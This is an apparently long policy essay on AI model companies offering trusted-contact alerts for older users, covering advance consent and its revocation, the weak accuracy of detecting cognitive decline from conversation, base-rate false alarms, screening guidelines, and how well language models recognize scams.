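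The company could ask again at a set age. Sixty-five would match FINRA's rule on temporary holds and, like that rule, would not require the company to judge anyone's mental capacity. Some users would find the question insulting. It would also miss users who gave a false birthday or none, and younger users with impairments, such as a 45-year-old with a brain injury.

After a diagnosis, people have a stronger reason to choose a trusted contact, and most still can. Kim told MDedge that it is usually possible to get a valid directive naming a representative even after an Alzheimer's diagnosis. But many people never get a diagnosis, and missed payments can begin years before one. A company that waited for users to mention a diagnosis would reach few cognitively vulnerable users, and would reach them late.

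It is best to ask at all three points, because the question is easy to repeat and someone who ignored it at 58 may see why it matters at 65. The company shouldn't require proof of a diagnosis, or refuse a user who mentions one.

### When she changes her mind

Suppose the woman named her daughter at 70 and explained the arrangement correctly. At 78 she deletes her daughter's name, so when the caller rings about the "safe account" at 79, the company has nobody to alert. Or suppose she keeps the name, but when the assistant warns her that it may contact her daughter about the transfer, she tells it not to.

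A user who removes her daughter as a trusted contact may have quarreled with her, or come to value her privacy more. She may have forgotten what the setting was for. Dementia can make people suspect their relatives of stealing, and a thief can tell a victim to remove anyone who might interfere. The removal looks the same to the company in every case.

Advance consent is permission a person gives now for something to happen later, when she may be unable to agree or may object. The question is whether consent she gave at 70, for example, should still bind her then.

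Laws differ on whether people need mental capacity to revoke decisions they made earlier. In England and Wales, a person can revoke a lasting power of attorney only while they have the capacity to do so. An advance refusal of medical treatment is easier to undo, because it is no longer valid if the person has since done something clearly inconsistent with it. In the United States, the Uniform Rights of the Terminally Ill Act, a model law from 1989, let people revoke a living will at any time, whatever their mental condition. These laws make revocation easiest where following the earlier decision could lead to the person's death.

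### The argument for holding her to it

Some people with bipolar disorder ask their doctors in advance to treat them during a future episode even if they refuse at the time, because they know from experience how an episode changes their judgment. These arrangements are often called Ulysses contracts. In Homer's *Odyssey*, Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths, so he has his crew tie him to the mast and tells them to ignore him if he begs for release.

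The philosopher Ronald Dworkin gave the best-known argument for applying this idea to dementia in *Life's Dominion* (1993). He distinguished people's interest in pleasant experiences from their "critical interests", which concern whether their life as a whole goes well by their own standards. He argued that autonomy matters because it lets people shape their lives around those standards. Someone with severe dementia can no longer do that, so the wishes they formed while competent should take priority, a principle Dworkin called "precedent autonomy".

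Dworkin discussed Margo, a real woman with Alzheimer's who seemed happy. She painted the same picture over and over and enjoyed her books, though she didn't read the pages in order. Dworkin imagined that she had once signed a document refusing treatment for any other serious illness. He concluded that respecting her autonomy meant following the document, even though she now enjoyed her life.

If that is right about Margo, an alert seems easy to justify. At 70, the woman may have cared a great deal about leaving her savings to her grandchildren. Texting her daughter to protect that wish is a far smaller imposition than letting Margo die.

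But Dworkin's argument applies only once she has lost the capacity to make a new decision. If she is still competent at 78, her decision at 78 takes priority, even on his view. The company would therefore have to know that she had lost capacity before it could overrule her on the grounds of precedent autonomy, and even experienced physicians watching videotapes often disagree about whether someone has capacity.

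Dementia also differs from the episodes that Ulysses contracts usually cover. A person with bipolar disorder recovers from an episode and can then say whether the contract was a good idea. Someone with dementia usually declines slowly and doesn't recover, so there is no obvious day when the contract should take effect and no later time when she could approve of it.

### The argument for letting her go

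In a 1995 reply to Dworkin, the legal scholar Rebecca Dresser pointed out that people who sign instructions about dementia have never had it and may know little about it. They might have decided differently had they understood how they would adapt. She also doubted that everyone cares as much as Dworkin supposed about their life having a coherent shape, and argued that the person with dementia has interests of her own that earlier instructions shouldn't override. In earlier work she had asked whether severe dementia might change someone so much that the person who signed the document was, in the relevant sense, a different person.

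At 70, the woman may have pictured one reassuring call. She can't have known how it would feel at 78 to have her daughter call every month about her spending. This objection is weak against a single message about a probable theft, but it gets stronger with each further alert.

Another philosopher, Agnieszka Jaworska, argued in 1999 that many people with Alzheimer's can still value things long after they start to need help acting on those values. If the woman objects at 78, she may therefore be expressing something she cares about, such as running her own home, even if she can no longer understand how the feature works.

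The dignity of risk is the idea that people with disabilities should be free to take ordinary risks, because a life without risk is diminished. Robert Perske wrote about it in 1972 in connection with people with intellectual disabilities. Meng and colleagues cite Tanis and Lewis, who use it to argue that people with cognitive disabilities should be able to make choices and take reasonable risks instead of having others shield them from all risk.

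The principle that people may choose their own risks is a good reason not to alert her daughter to overly generous donations to a cat shelter. But it is a poor reason to keep quiet about the "safe account", because she thinks she is protecting her savings, not risking them. The principle also supports her right to delete her trusted contact. Going without this safeguard is itself a risk that people may choose, and most people her age have never had one like it.

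### Helping her decide again

Supported decision-making avoids some of this conflict because someone helps the woman make the decision now, at 78, instead of choosing between her current wishes and those she had at 70. Article 12 of the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, adopted in 2006, requires countries to give disabled people access to the support they need to exercise their legal capacity. *Better palliative care for people with a dementia* describes Ireland's Assisted Decision Making (Capacity) Act of 2015 as a possible model for other countries. Under the Irish law, a person can appoint an assistant who gathers and explains information but has no power to decide.

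When the woman deletes her daughter's name, the AI assistant could show her what she wrote at 70 and ask whether anything has changed. She might want a different contact, or alerts only about large transfers. She might say that she and Anna aren't speaking. If she still wants to remove the name, the assistant removes it.

Helping someone decide can easily turn into steering them. A doctor told Meng and colleagues about a patient who didn't understand some of the options in a system, "so we choose for him and then tell him what to do next." Paul (2024) warns that researchers who help people with dementia decide whether to join their own studies may have a conflict of interest. An AI company would have one too, because it may want users to keep their contacts for the good publicity, or to drop them because each alert carries a legal risk. The assistant should therefore ask the user once, in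 neutral words, whether to keep the contact, and accept the answer.

The company also shouldn't make it harder to leave than to join. If it accepted her consent at 70 after three questions, it can't fairly demand a doctor's letter when she withdraws it at 78.

### What people want from advance instructions

*Advance directives in dementia* (2010), a summary of a research review, suggests that strict binding might not work well. According to the review, people generally regard advance directives as valid, but the directives seem to have little effect. Requests for euthanasia cause the biggest problems, and refusals of treatment cause lesser ones. It is hard to follow a directive against the current wishes of the person who signed it, and a company's reviewers might hesitate in the same way.

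People may not want their advance instructions to be strictly binding. *Older Adults' Attitudes Toward Enrollment of Noncompetent Subjects Participating in Alzheimer's Research* reports a survey of 538 people aged 65 and over about giving advance consent to research and letting a representative depart from it. *Toward Revising the Ethical Boundaries of Research With Noncompetent Subjects* reports that Karlawish and colleagues found people willing to give their representatives some leeway over future research decisions. Kim likewise recommended that representatives treat written instructions as guidance rather than a fixed rule.

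English law also takes a middle course for people who have lost capacity. Anyone deciding on their behalf must consider their past and present wishes, especially any they wrote down while they had capacity. The decision-maker must also consult anyone the person has named for that purpose, if practicable and appropriate. Like a trusted contact, the named person has a right to hear about a problem but not to settle it. A court or care team can spend weeks weighing old wishes against new ones, but a company facing an imminent transfer doesn't have that time, so it needs a rule that the user agreed to beforehand.

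### Four ways to handle a removal

The simplest design lets the user delete her trusted contact immediately. This respects her decision and doesn't require anyone to assess her mental capacity. But a scammer on the phone could get her to remove her daughter in seconds, or she could reverse a carefully made choice while confused.

A cooling-off period would keep the trusted contact in place for, say, three days after the user asked to remove them. The assistant would remind her of the request, and she could cancel it. This would stop a scam caller who needs the money that afternoon, but not someone who has courted her online for months. The removal must go ahead unless she cancels it. If it required confirmation on the third day, a woman with a poor memory might ask every week to remove her daughter as a contact and never succeed.

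The company could also ask her every year whether she still wants the contact, as NASAA proposes for brokerages. Eight yearly confirmations would be much better evidence of a settled wish than one old form. If she doesn't answer, it is better to keep the contact, provided that the company keeps sending reminders and removal stays easy. Ending the arrangement would leave people with failing memories without a contact just when they need one. Some people will keep a contact they no longer want, but they can remove that contact more easily than they can replace one they have forgotten they lost.

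Finally, the company could tell the daughter that she is no longer a trusted contact, which might prompt her to call. But the notice is itself a kind of alert, and it goes to the person the woman has just decided to exclude. If the woman knows in advance that it will be sent, she might keep a contact she dislikes to avoid an argument.

A woman being coached by a thief and a woman escaping a controlling son both want to remove their trusted contact quickly and quietly. The company can't reliably tell them apart, so a delay or notice that slows or exposes one of them will do the same to the other.

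By default, a user should be able to remove a trusted contact immediately and without the company sending a notice, because the law presumes that she has capacity and the company can't show otherwise. Users who want more protection from themselves could agree at setup to a three-day delay on removals, and to let the company send an alert about a suspected scam even if they object at the time.

This limited promise is closer to Ulysses at the mast than a promise about dementia would be. A scam, like the Sirens' song, distorts judgment for a while and then ends. Afterward, the woman can say whether she is glad that her daughter rang, and if she isn't, she can cancel the promise. Dementia has no such end, so if she objects to an alert about her memory, the company shouldn't send it, whatever she agreed to at 70.

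## How well conversation reveals cognitive decline

A woman's agreement that her daughter should hear about memory problems helps only if the software can recognize them. Researchers can often tell people with dementia from healthy people using recordings of them describing a picture, but they are less accurate with mild impairment. The main recent studies asked people to perform a task or answer an interviewer's questions, which is very different from asking an assistant for a recipe. Even a correct detection would not establish whether the woman has the capacity to make a particular decision.

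### Signs in speech and writing

Alzheimer's disease affects speech early. *Explainable and Generalisable LLM-based Cognitive Decline Detection with Spontaneous Speech* (Cui, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists the usual signs. People pause and hesitate more, struggle to find words, repeat themselves, use a smaller vocabulary, rely on vague expressions and misuse pronouns. A woman might ask for "the thing you boil water in" because she can't think of "kettle", or complain about what "he" did without saying who he is. Her speech may also lose coherence, so that an explanation of a gas bill turns into an account of her sister's wedding.

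Studies cited in *Challenges in Automatic Speech Recognition for Adults with Cognitive Impairment* (Cohn, Lanzi and colleagues, 2026) found that people with cognitive impairment also speak more slowly and quietly, with a hoarser voice and a lower, flatter pitch.

Typed messages contain no pauses or tone of voice. Typing rhythm might partly replace them, since a long gap before a word could mean that the user was searching for it, but it could also mean that she has arthritis or that the phone rang. An AI company can measure the rhythm only if its app records when each key is pressed.

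An assistant that remembers past conversations could also notice when a user has forgotten one and asks the same question again. But healthy users repeat questions too, either to get a better answer or because they assume the assistant has forgotten.

### How a classifier learns to recognize decline

A classifier is software that sorts cases into groups. To build one, researchers collect speech or writing from people whose cognitive status they have established separately, using a reference standard. This might be a specialist's diagnosis, a score on a short test or the person's own opinion. The researchers adjust the classifier until its output matches the reference standard for these examples. Then they test it on different people, because if the same person's recordings appeared in both training and testing, the classifier could do well just by recognizing the voice.

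Cui and colleagues started with Kimi-Audio, a general model trained on more than 13 million hours of audio. They adjusted a small part of it to estimate the probability that a speaker had normal cognition, mild impairment or dementia-level impairment. They set aside 52 of the 166 people in their own sample for the final test.

Three measures matter most for a company that might act on the result:

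- Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition whom the classifier flags.
- Specificity is the share of people without the condition whom it correctly leaves alone.
- Positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who really have the condition.

Many studies report accuracy instead, which is the share of all people the classifier gets right. Accuracy can mislead when one group is much larger than the other. If 90% of users are healthy, a classifier that never flags anyone is 90% accurate but misses everyone with cognitive decline.

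Researchers can usually raise sensitivity by flagging people on weaker evidence, but this lowers specificity. A company that wants few false alarms has to accept more missed cases.

### Results on set tasks

Cui and colleagues got their best result with the "Cookie Theft" picture, a drawing that clinicians have long used to get patients talking. The recordings came from 330 English speakers, about half healthy and half with Alzheimer's. The system classified 89% of the test group correctly. But nobody in this dataset had mild impairment, so the system only had to distinguish healthy people from people with Alzheimer's.

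The system was 86% accurate on a Chinese dataset of 175 people that included some with mild impairment. On the researchers' own sample from Beijing, which had more mildly impaired people and fewer with dementia, its accuracy was between 51% and 64%, depending on the task. Random guessing among the three categories would be right a third of the time. When the researchers trained the system on several datasets together and combined its answers on four tasks, accuracy reached 70%.

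Of the four tasks in Beijing, the one closest to conversation worked best. People talked for three minutes about their family, hobbies and health, and the system classified 64% of them correctly. Cui and colleagues suggest that free talk reveals more of the differences in vocabulary and organization. That would help assistants, but the test included only 52 people, so the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 52% to 75%.

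The reference standard in the Beijing study was also weak. The researchers sorted people by their scores on two short screening tests and, when the tests disagreed, used the more impaired category. No specialist confirmed the results. Some people may therefore have been mislabeled, so the system may have been marked wrong for some correct classifications and right for some incorrect ones.

In the study, a model that worked only from automatic transcripts classified 80% of the Cookie Theft group correctly, nine points less than the system that used the audio. A company whose users mostly type would lose the same information about pauses and tone. The researchers also tried Gemini 2.5 Flash, a general-purpose Google model, with a few examples but no special training. It scored 64% on the Cookie Theft recordings and 39% on the Chinese dataset. A model can evidently converse well without being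 good at spotting decline, though newer models may do better.

Cui and colleagues' system also writes an explanation for each classification, such as a note that the speaker hesitated and had trouble finding words. Clinicians rated these explanations highly for relevance and for matching the recordings. But healthy people hesitate too, so an explanation can describe a recording accurately and still support the wrong conclusion. This limits how well an AI company's reviewers could use the explanations to catch errors. The clinicians rated explanations of wrong classifications as somewhat less relevant, which might help a reviewer a little, but they weren't asked to decide whether the classifications were right.

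### Mild impairment across 54 studies

*Diagnostic utility of speech-based biomarkers in mild cognitive impairment* (Jafari, Andrew and Rockwood, 2025) is the best summary of the evidence on mild impairment. It reviews 54 studies. Across those that gave suitable figures, sensitivity averaged 80% and specificity 77%, so a typical classifier missed one in five people with mild impairment and wrongly flagged nearly one in four without it.

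Individual studies varied widely. One that measured silent pauses had a specificity of 50%, so it wrongly flagged half of the healthy people. Another, which counted pauses and sounds such as "uh", had a specificity of 95% but a sensitivity of only 44%. Jafari and colleagues report no statistical evidence that the studies differed by more than chance. That result is hard to believe given this spread, and may reflect the wide margin of error their method gave each study.

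Age is another reason for caution. In a study from Cyprus, analysis of a two-minute interview identified 89% of people with mild impairment. But the impaired group was 83 years old on average, and the healthy group was 74. Voices and speech change with age, so the analysis may have partly measured how old people were. A much larger American study, with 797 people and a smaller age gap, got weaker results. Given one randomly chosen impaired person and one healthy person, its classifier would rate the impaired person as more likely to be impaired about 74% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

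### Chatbot interviews and perceived decline

In *Conversational AI for Perceived Cognitive Decline Screening in Older Adults*, Gautam, Sargent and colleagues (2026) tested a setup closer to an AI assistant. A chatbot conducted written interviews with 153 Americans aged 55 and over about their lives, work, friendships and health. The researchers then checked whether AI models could tell from the answers which participants believed their cognition was declining.

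The reference standard was one question that participants answered before the interview: "Do you believe you're experiencing cognitive decline?" Fifty-three people said yes, but nobody examined them to check whether they were right.

The best method classified 23 of the 31 people in the test group correctly, or 74%. Its published scores imply that it found 8 of the 11 who thought they were declining and wrongly flagged 5 of the other 20. With so few people, the true accuracy could be anywhere from 57% to 86%. The researchers tried 18 combinations of models and methods on the same 31 people, with accuracies ranging from 48% to 74%. Because this one was picked for its high score, it would probably do worse on new people.

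The interview also made the task easier than it would be in ordinary use, because the chatbot asked some participants whether they had noticed changes in how well they stayed on track in conversations and whether they ever got disoriented in familiar places. If a participant said yes, a model could rely on that answer and learn little from how the person wrote.

The researchers also used the interview answers to predict each participant's scores on other measures. The answers explained at most 6% of the variation in the only objective test, a timed task in which people compared letters, but up to 22% of the variation in neuroticism, a personality trait that includes a tendency to worry.

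Questionnaires and short tests worked better than the interview, classifying 27 of 31 people correctly. That comparison makes the questionnaires look better than they are, because some included questions about changes in memory and judgment, which covered nearly the same topics as the original question.

People's worries about their memory are a poor guide to whether they have dementia. Between half and three-quarters of adults have at least minor concerns about their memory, according to research cited in USPSTF's *Cognitive Impairment in Older Adults* (2020), and most of them don't have dementia. Aliberti and colleagues found that people with undiagnosed dementia were less likely to complain of memory trouble. Software that detects these worries would therefore flag many healthy people and miss some of those at greatest risk.

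Knowing that a user is worried could still be useful, because she may want to name a trusted contact. An assistant can find this out by asking her, without a classifier.

### Interviews before a clinic visit

AI interviews may be more useful when a doctor reads the result. *Designing and Evaluating a Conversational Agent for Early Diagnosis of Alzheimer's Disease* (Breithaupt, Choi and colleagues, 2025) describes a voice system that interviewed 30 people with suspected dementia before they visited a specialist clinic. A husband, wife or adult child could answer too. The system asked about roughly 30 topics, including memory, language and changes in personality, and waited through silences of 5 to 10 seconds to give people time to think.

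The researchers report promising agreement between the symptoms the system recorded and those that specialists found in their own interviews. The system did not diagnose anyone. Everyone already had a reason to be there, a relative could correct the patient's account, and a clinician reviewed the transcript. A company that quietly analyzed its users' conversations would have none of these advantages.

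### Commands to a voice assistant

Cohn and colleagues used recordings of 83 older people talking to Amazon's voice assistant, Alexa. The participants read out a fixed list of commands, such as asking for the time or setting a reminder. The researchers measured how well Whisper, a widely used speech recognition model, transcribed each command. They didn't try to detect impairment.

Whisper made significantly more errors with the 25 people who had dementia than with the 30 healthy people. It made no more errors with the 28 who had mild impairment. A larger version of Whisper narrowed the gap for people with dementia, so better software may remove much of it.

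The speakers with dementia talked more slowly and quietly, as expected, but their recordings contained proportionally less silence than those of healthy speakers, the opposite of the usual pattern. This may be because reading a command aloud requires no search for words or ideas. A classifier that learned from picture descriptions to treat pauses as a warning sign could therefore make errors on short commands.

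### Ordinary use and change over time

None of these four studies used people's everyday requests to an assistant. Cui and colleagues recorded people in quiet, soundproof rooms and gave them instructions. Gautam and colleagues' chatbot chose the questions, and Cohn and colleagues supplied the words. In ordinary use, a woman might ask for the weather, paste in a letter from her insurer and then say nothing for a week. Short requests contain little evidence of decline, and a television may be on in the background.

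A company has one advantage over the researchers, because it may hold years of a user's messages instead of three minutes of speech. It could compare her with her own past instead of with other people, so that a lifelong accent or habit of speaking vaguely would no longer be mistaken for a sign of decline. A steady fall in her vocabulary over two years would be much better evidence of decline than a small vocabulary on one day.

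But the accuracy figures above come from comparing different people at one time, so they don't show how well software would detect change in one person. The company would also need a record from when the user was healthy. A woman who first tries an assistant at 79 may already have declined, and her baseline would then include the impairment. Switching from typing to voice, starting a new medicine or losing her husband could also look like decline.

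Cognitive decline isn't always permanent. USPSTF cites studies in which 10% to 40% of people with mild cognitive impairment returned to normal within about four to five years. If a company had told a user's daughter about the impairment, it couldn't easily withdraw the message.

### Other explanations for the same signs

People who speak English as a second language may search for words, choose simpler ones and get pronouns wrong. A classifier trained mostly on native speakers could misclassify these as signs of impairment. Limited schooling can have a similar effect. It can also affect the reference standard, because scores on common screening tests depend partly on education and culture, as Gautam and colleagues point out. A classifier trained on those scores may learn to detect limited schooling.

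Speech recognition makes the problem worse. Cohn and colleagues cite research showing that it is less accurate for people with some regional or foreign accents and for speakers of African American English. They also cite a study in which software detected dementia better from transcripts full of recognition errors than from corrected ones. The errors were evidently a useful clue, but if a company's classifier relies on them, a healthy user whose accent causes such errors could look impaired.

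Depression can also slow speech and make people hesitate. *Performance of Automatic Speech Analysis in Detecting Depression*, a review that combined 81 studies, found that software identified 84% of people with depression based on each study's best result, and 63% based on the worst. Because the signs overlap, a classifier built to find cognitive decline may flag people who are depressed. They may need help too, but a message to their children about memory loss would be wrong and could be cruel.

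Sedatives and some other medicines can cloud thinking. The impairment is real, but a doctor may be able to reverse it by changing the prescription. Someone with hearing loss may seem confused because he misheard the assistant and gave an answer that doesn't fit the question, when he only needs the volume turned up.

Cui and colleagues considered psychiatric conditions, medication and substance misuse when choosing participants, and required hearing and vision good enough for the tasks. That was sensible for a study of speech and dementia, but an AI company can't choose its users that way, so it should expect lower accuracy.

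The company also can't be sure whose words it is analyzing. If a married couple share an account, a switch from one spouse to the other may look like a sudden decline. A user may paste in an email from her brother or a page from a website. If she uses an AI tool to tidy up her writing, the result may be fluent even if she struggled to write it. People who find writing harder may use such tools more, which would hide the decline that the software is meant to detect.

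### Why most flags can be wrong

A classifier that seems accurate can still produce mostly false alarms when few people have the condition. The figures below are illustrative and do not come from any real product.

Suppose 10,000 people use an assistant, 10% of them are impaired, and a classifier detects impairment with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%. It flags 800 of the 1,000 impaired users and misses 200. It also wrongly flags 900 of the 9,000 unimpaired users. Of the 1,700 flags, 800 are correct, so the positive predictive value is 47%.

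A company might want to find only new decline, when an early warning would help most. If 2% of users had recently begun to decline, the same classifier would correctly flag 160 people and wrongly flag 980, so only 14% of its flags would be right.

The assumed specificity of 90% is also high for mild impairment. Jafari and colleagues found an average of 77%. At that rate, the first example would produce 2,070 false flags, and 28% of all flags would be correct.

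The USPSTF estimates that 3.2% of Americans aged 65 to 74 and 29.3% of those aged 85 and over have dementia. It also reports that the Mini-Mental State Examination, the most studied screening test, has a sensitivity of 89% and a specificity of 90% for dementia. The last two rows of the table show how that test would perform in each age group.

| What the check looks for, among 10,000 people | Share affected | Sensitivity | Specificity | True flags | False flags | Flags that are right |
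|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any impairment | 10% | 80% | 90% | 800 | 900 | 47% |
| New decline | 2% | 80% | 90% | 160 | 980 | 14% |
| Any impairment, with lower specificity | 10% | 80% | 77% | 800 | 2,070 | 28% |
| Dementia at 65 to 74 | 3.2% | 89% | 90% | 285 | 968 | 23% |
| Dementia at 85 and over | 29.3% | 89% | 90% | 2,608 | 707 | 79% |

So the same test can be wrong about most of the younger people it flags but right about most of the oldest. A company that doesn't know its users' ages can't tell which is the case.

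Raising the threshold doesn't necessarily solve the problem. In Jafari and colleagues' review, the study with 95% specificity had 44% sensitivity. In the first example, a test with those rates would correctly flag about 436 people and wrongly flag about 487. About 47% of its flags would be right, the same share as before, but it would miss more than half of the impaired users.

Software that runs continuously has many chances to make a mistake. Suppose a company checks every user once a month with a specificity of 99%. A healthy user has a 99% chance of passing each check, but only an 89% chance (0.99^12) of passing all 12 in a year. About 11% of healthy users would therefore be falsely flagged at least once.

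That calculation assumes each month's errors are independent, which they probably aren't. If the software mistakes a man's accent for impairment in January, it will probably do so again in February. Fewer people would then get a false flag over the year, but the same people would get one repeatedly. Waiting for a second flag before acting would therefore help the company avoid errors caused by a bad night's sleep, but not errors caused by the way a user always talks.

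### Comparison with financial records

Gresenz and colleagues' study of missed payments showed that money problems can appear years before a diagnosis. The conversation studies are far smaller and didn't follow participants over several years.

Financial records also avoid some of the confounders, since neither a customer's accent nor an AI writing tool changes the record of a missed card payment.

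But an early sign can still be a poor test. Gresenz and colleagues' figures imply that the chance of a missed payment had risen only from roughly 7.5% to 9% by one year before diagnosis. Suppose that 200 of a bank's 10,000 customers are a year away from a diagnosis and that everyone else misses payments at the 7.5% rate. If the bank flagged every customer who missed a payment, it would flag 18 of the 200 and 735 others, so only about 2% of its flags would be right.

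A bank could do better by combining several signs, such as missed payments, repeated transfers and forgotten passwords. It could also compare each customer's behavior with their own past behavior. Conversation studies have not yet shown that an assistant can do this well. An AI company usually can't see bank records unless the user connects their accounts. Neither Gresenz and colleagues nor Cui and colleagues tested both financial records and conversation on the same people, so we can't tell from their studies how much conversation would add to what a bank already knows.

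### Whether to screen people who haven't asked

Doctors have debated for years whether to test older people for cognitive impairment when nobody has noticed a problem. The US Preventive Services Task Force (USPSTF) is a panel of medical experts whose grades determine which preventive services most insurers must cover at no cost to the patient. In February 2020, it concluded that there was too little evidence to weigh the benefits of this screening against its harms. It stressed that it was not recommending for or against screening.

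That position still stands. The Task Force is working on an update, but its members could not meet for much of 2025 and 2026. *The USPSTF Defended Its Purpose. The Fight Is Around It* (AcademyHealth, 2026) describes the meeting on November 19 and 20, 2026, the first to take up recommendations since March 2025. Its agenda had three draft recommendations, on cervical cancer, alcohol use and depression around childbirth.

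The Task Force's main problem was a lack of evidence that finding impairment through screening helps people. The best-known test is fairly good at finding dementia, but the Task Force found only one trial, of 4,005 people, that compared screening with no screening. After a year, the screened group had no better quality of life and had done no more planning for future care, but it also had no more depression or anxiety.

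The trial had serious gaps. Of the people assessed for it, 38% refused to take part, and 42% of the data on quality of life was missing by the end. Among people who screened positive, 66% refused a diagnostic assessment, even though they had agreed to the screening. That result should still worry any company that wants to screen its users, because users who never agreed to a test would have even less reason to welcome the result.

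Early detection may let a doctor find a treatable cause, and it gives the person time to plan, which could include naming a trusted contact. The USPSTF acknowledges this but says that trials haven't clearly demonstrated any of the possible benefits. Some studies have found more stress and depression among people who know they have a diagnosis, while others have not.

The research plan for the update, USPSTF's *Cognitive Impairment in Older Adults* (2025), excludes accuracy studies that recruited people from memory clinics or compared a group of known patients with a healthy group. Such studies tend to make tests look more accurate than they are, because the differences between the groups are unusually clear. The plan also requires a clinical assessment or full neuropsychological testing as the reference standard. Neither the test scores that Cui and colleagues used in Beijing nor the single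 question that Gautam and colleagues asked would meet that requirement.

Reviewers will also look for harm from the label itself, including effects on people's insurance, driving and independence. A trusted contact alert could cause these harms as easily as a doctor's note. A son who hears that his mother may have dementia might take away her car keys before anyone has examined her.

However, the update may not settle the question for AI companies. The plan covers financial planning but excludes cost-related outcomes, so savings protected from theft might not count as a benefit. A trusted contact could be worthwhile for protecting savings even if screening did nothing for anyone's health, but someone would have to test that directly.

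Screening by a doctor also comes with help that software lacks. Medicare has included a check for cognitive impairment in its annual wellness visit since 2011. Grover and Burt (2026), in *Annual wellness visits, cognitive function, and early dementia diagnosis*, describe a study in which people who had the visit were more likely to have mild impairment identified sooner. People who attend may take more interest in their health, so the visit itself may not fully explain the difference. They also chose to go, and a clinician who noticed a problem could order further tests.

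Even patients with a doctor may wait a long time for those tests. Breithaupt and colleagues cite an average wait of more than a year for memory clinics. *Alzheimer Disease Referral Pathways Strain Under Push for Early Detection* (McNulty, 2026) reports on a meeting in Cleveland where clinicians and researchers said that earlier detection was already outpacing the supply of specialists. They worried that online screening, among other advances, might widen the gap for patients who rarely see a doctor. If AI companies wrongly flagged hundreds of thousands of people, those who are ill would wait longer.

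An AI company therefore doesn't currently have good grounds to screen users' conversations for cognitive decline without asking them, and it has even weaker grounds to tell a relative the result. It could offer a memory check that the user starts herself, show the result only to her, and explain clearly how often such checks are wrong.

Responding to a concern that a user raises is different from screening her for cognitive decline. The US Preventive Services Task Force (USPSTF) doesn't count it as screening when a doctor follows up on symptoms that a patient or relative has noticed, and it encourages doctors to stay alert to such signs. If a woman tells her assistant that she keeps losing her way home, the assistant can respond without analyzing her pauses. It should suggest that she see a doctor, mention that some causes are treatable, and ask whether she would like someone to go with her.

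## Spotting exploitation and deciding when to alert

A company can respond to what a user is about to do without assessing her cognition. It can look for signs that someone is taking her money, such as a stranger asking her to keep a payment secret.

### Signs of exploitation

Thieves rely on a fairly small set of tricks. For *Exposed to Scams*, DeLiema, Fletcher and colleagues (2019) surveyed 1,408 Americans and Canadians who had reported a scam. Among those who responded to the scammer, people who lost money were more likely to have felt short of time, to have felt intimidated, and to have thought the scammer seemed official. Scammers often tell their targets not to talk to anyone, and coach them on how to answer a bank teller's questions.

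An assistant could look for several signs of this:

- secrecy, such as an instruction not to tell the family or the bank
- urgency, such as a threat of arrest unless she pays today
- a payment that is hard to reverse, such as gift cards or cash fed into a cryptocurrency machine
- a new "friend" she has never met who needs money or recommends an investment
- a vague story, such as a boat she must pay for in cash but can't describe
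- a relative who answers for her and wants to be added to her account.

Each sign can have an innocent explanation. A grandmother may buy gift cards every December, and a surprise party has to be secret. One sign is usually only a reason to ask a question, but two or three together are much stronger evidence of exploitation. In American Banker's *AARP's Jilenne Gunther has advice for banks on elder fraud*, Gunther, who runs a training program for bank staff, says that some cases involving pushy relatives turn out not to be exploitation, and that staff find this out by asking.

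### How well language models recognize scams

*An Explainable Agentic System for Detection of Conversational Scams with Summary-Based Memory* (Adnan, Manjunath and Khare, 2026) reports the best recent result. Its system reads a conversation as it happens and keeps a running summary of who the other person claims to be and what they have asked for. It checks for a scam every five messages if nothing seems wrong, and every two messages if the threat looks high.

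The researchers tested it on 128 scam conversations, most of them real, and 150 innocent ones. It caught 126 of the scams (98.4%) and wrongly flagged four of the innocent conversations (2.7%). It also caught all 83 conversations between a researcher and romance scammers. The median length of these conversations was 469 messages, and the median first warning came at message 6.

We can't judge from the false-alarm rate how the system handles the innocent conversations most likely to fool it, because the test included too few of them. Of the 150 innocent conversations, 135 came from general collections of dialogue, and only 15, such as a genuine fraud alert from a bank, were designed to resemble scams. The romance collection contained no innocent conversations, so we can't tell how many real new friendships the system would flag by message 6.

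A harder test gave much more varied results. For *Beyond Detection*, Xu, Zafar and colleagues (2026) wrote 300 conversations about renting a home, 240 of them scams. Legitimate and fraudulent versions shared features such as deposits, delayed viewings and requests for documents. At up to five points in each conversation, a model had to choose whether to continue, tell the user to verify something, warn them, or stop.

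| Model | Scams in which it intervened | Legitimate conversations in which it intervened |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 96% | 2% |
| GPT-4o | 55% | 20% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 50% | 2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24% | 32% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0% | 0% |

Llama intervened at least as often in legitimate conversations as in scams, so its warnings were not evidence of a scam. The best model intervened often in scams and rarely in legitimate conversations. Today's leading models are newer than the five tested and may do better, but companies often use small, cheap models to monitor conversations. Xu and colleagues also counted advice to verify something as an intervention, so many of the false alarms may have been harmless.

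Claude correctly identified the problem in 195 of the 231 scams where it intervened. In the other 36, it might, for example, have told the user to check a landlord's identity when the landlord was real but the payment link was fake. A contact who received that explanation could check the landlord's identity and wrongly conclude that there was no scam.

In both studies, the software could read the scammer's messages. An assistant usually gets only the user's account, and she may leave out the part that would reveal the scam. The assistant can help most when she pastes in the messages and asks what to reply.

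Scams are also rare in everyday conversation. FINRA Foundation's *Confident You Can Detect Financial Fraud?* (2026) reports that 14% of US adults lose money to fraud each year. Suppose each user has 200 conversations a year, and each victim mentions the scam in one of them. Only seven conversations in 10,000 would involve a scam. With the error rates that Adnan and colleagues found, the software would flag those seven and about 270 that did not.

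The company could do much better by checking only conversations in which the user talks about sending money to someone new. If these made up one conversation in 100 and included all the scams, 7% of them would involve a scam, and nearly three-quarters of the flags would be correct. But conversations about money are easier to mistake for scams. If the false-alarm rate rose to 20%, as it did for GPT-4o, only 27% of the flags would be correct.

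### When the signs come one at a time

A woman may mention a new friend on Monday, an argument with her daughter on Wednesday and a gift card on Friday. In *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants*, Peart, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested whether models connect scattered hints like these. They wrote a conversation of 21 messages about everyday tasks, with five hints of depression, psychosis or domestic abuse. They put all five hints in the last message in some versions and spread them out in others.

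Two mental health support workers decided how strongly an assistant should respond in each case, and they agreed in 15 of 18 cases. Spreading out the hints almost never changed their answer, but it greatly changed the models' responses. GPT-5.5 met the support workers' standard in 59% of conversations when the hints came together and in 3% when they were spread out. Claude Opus 5's rate fell only from 97% to 87%.

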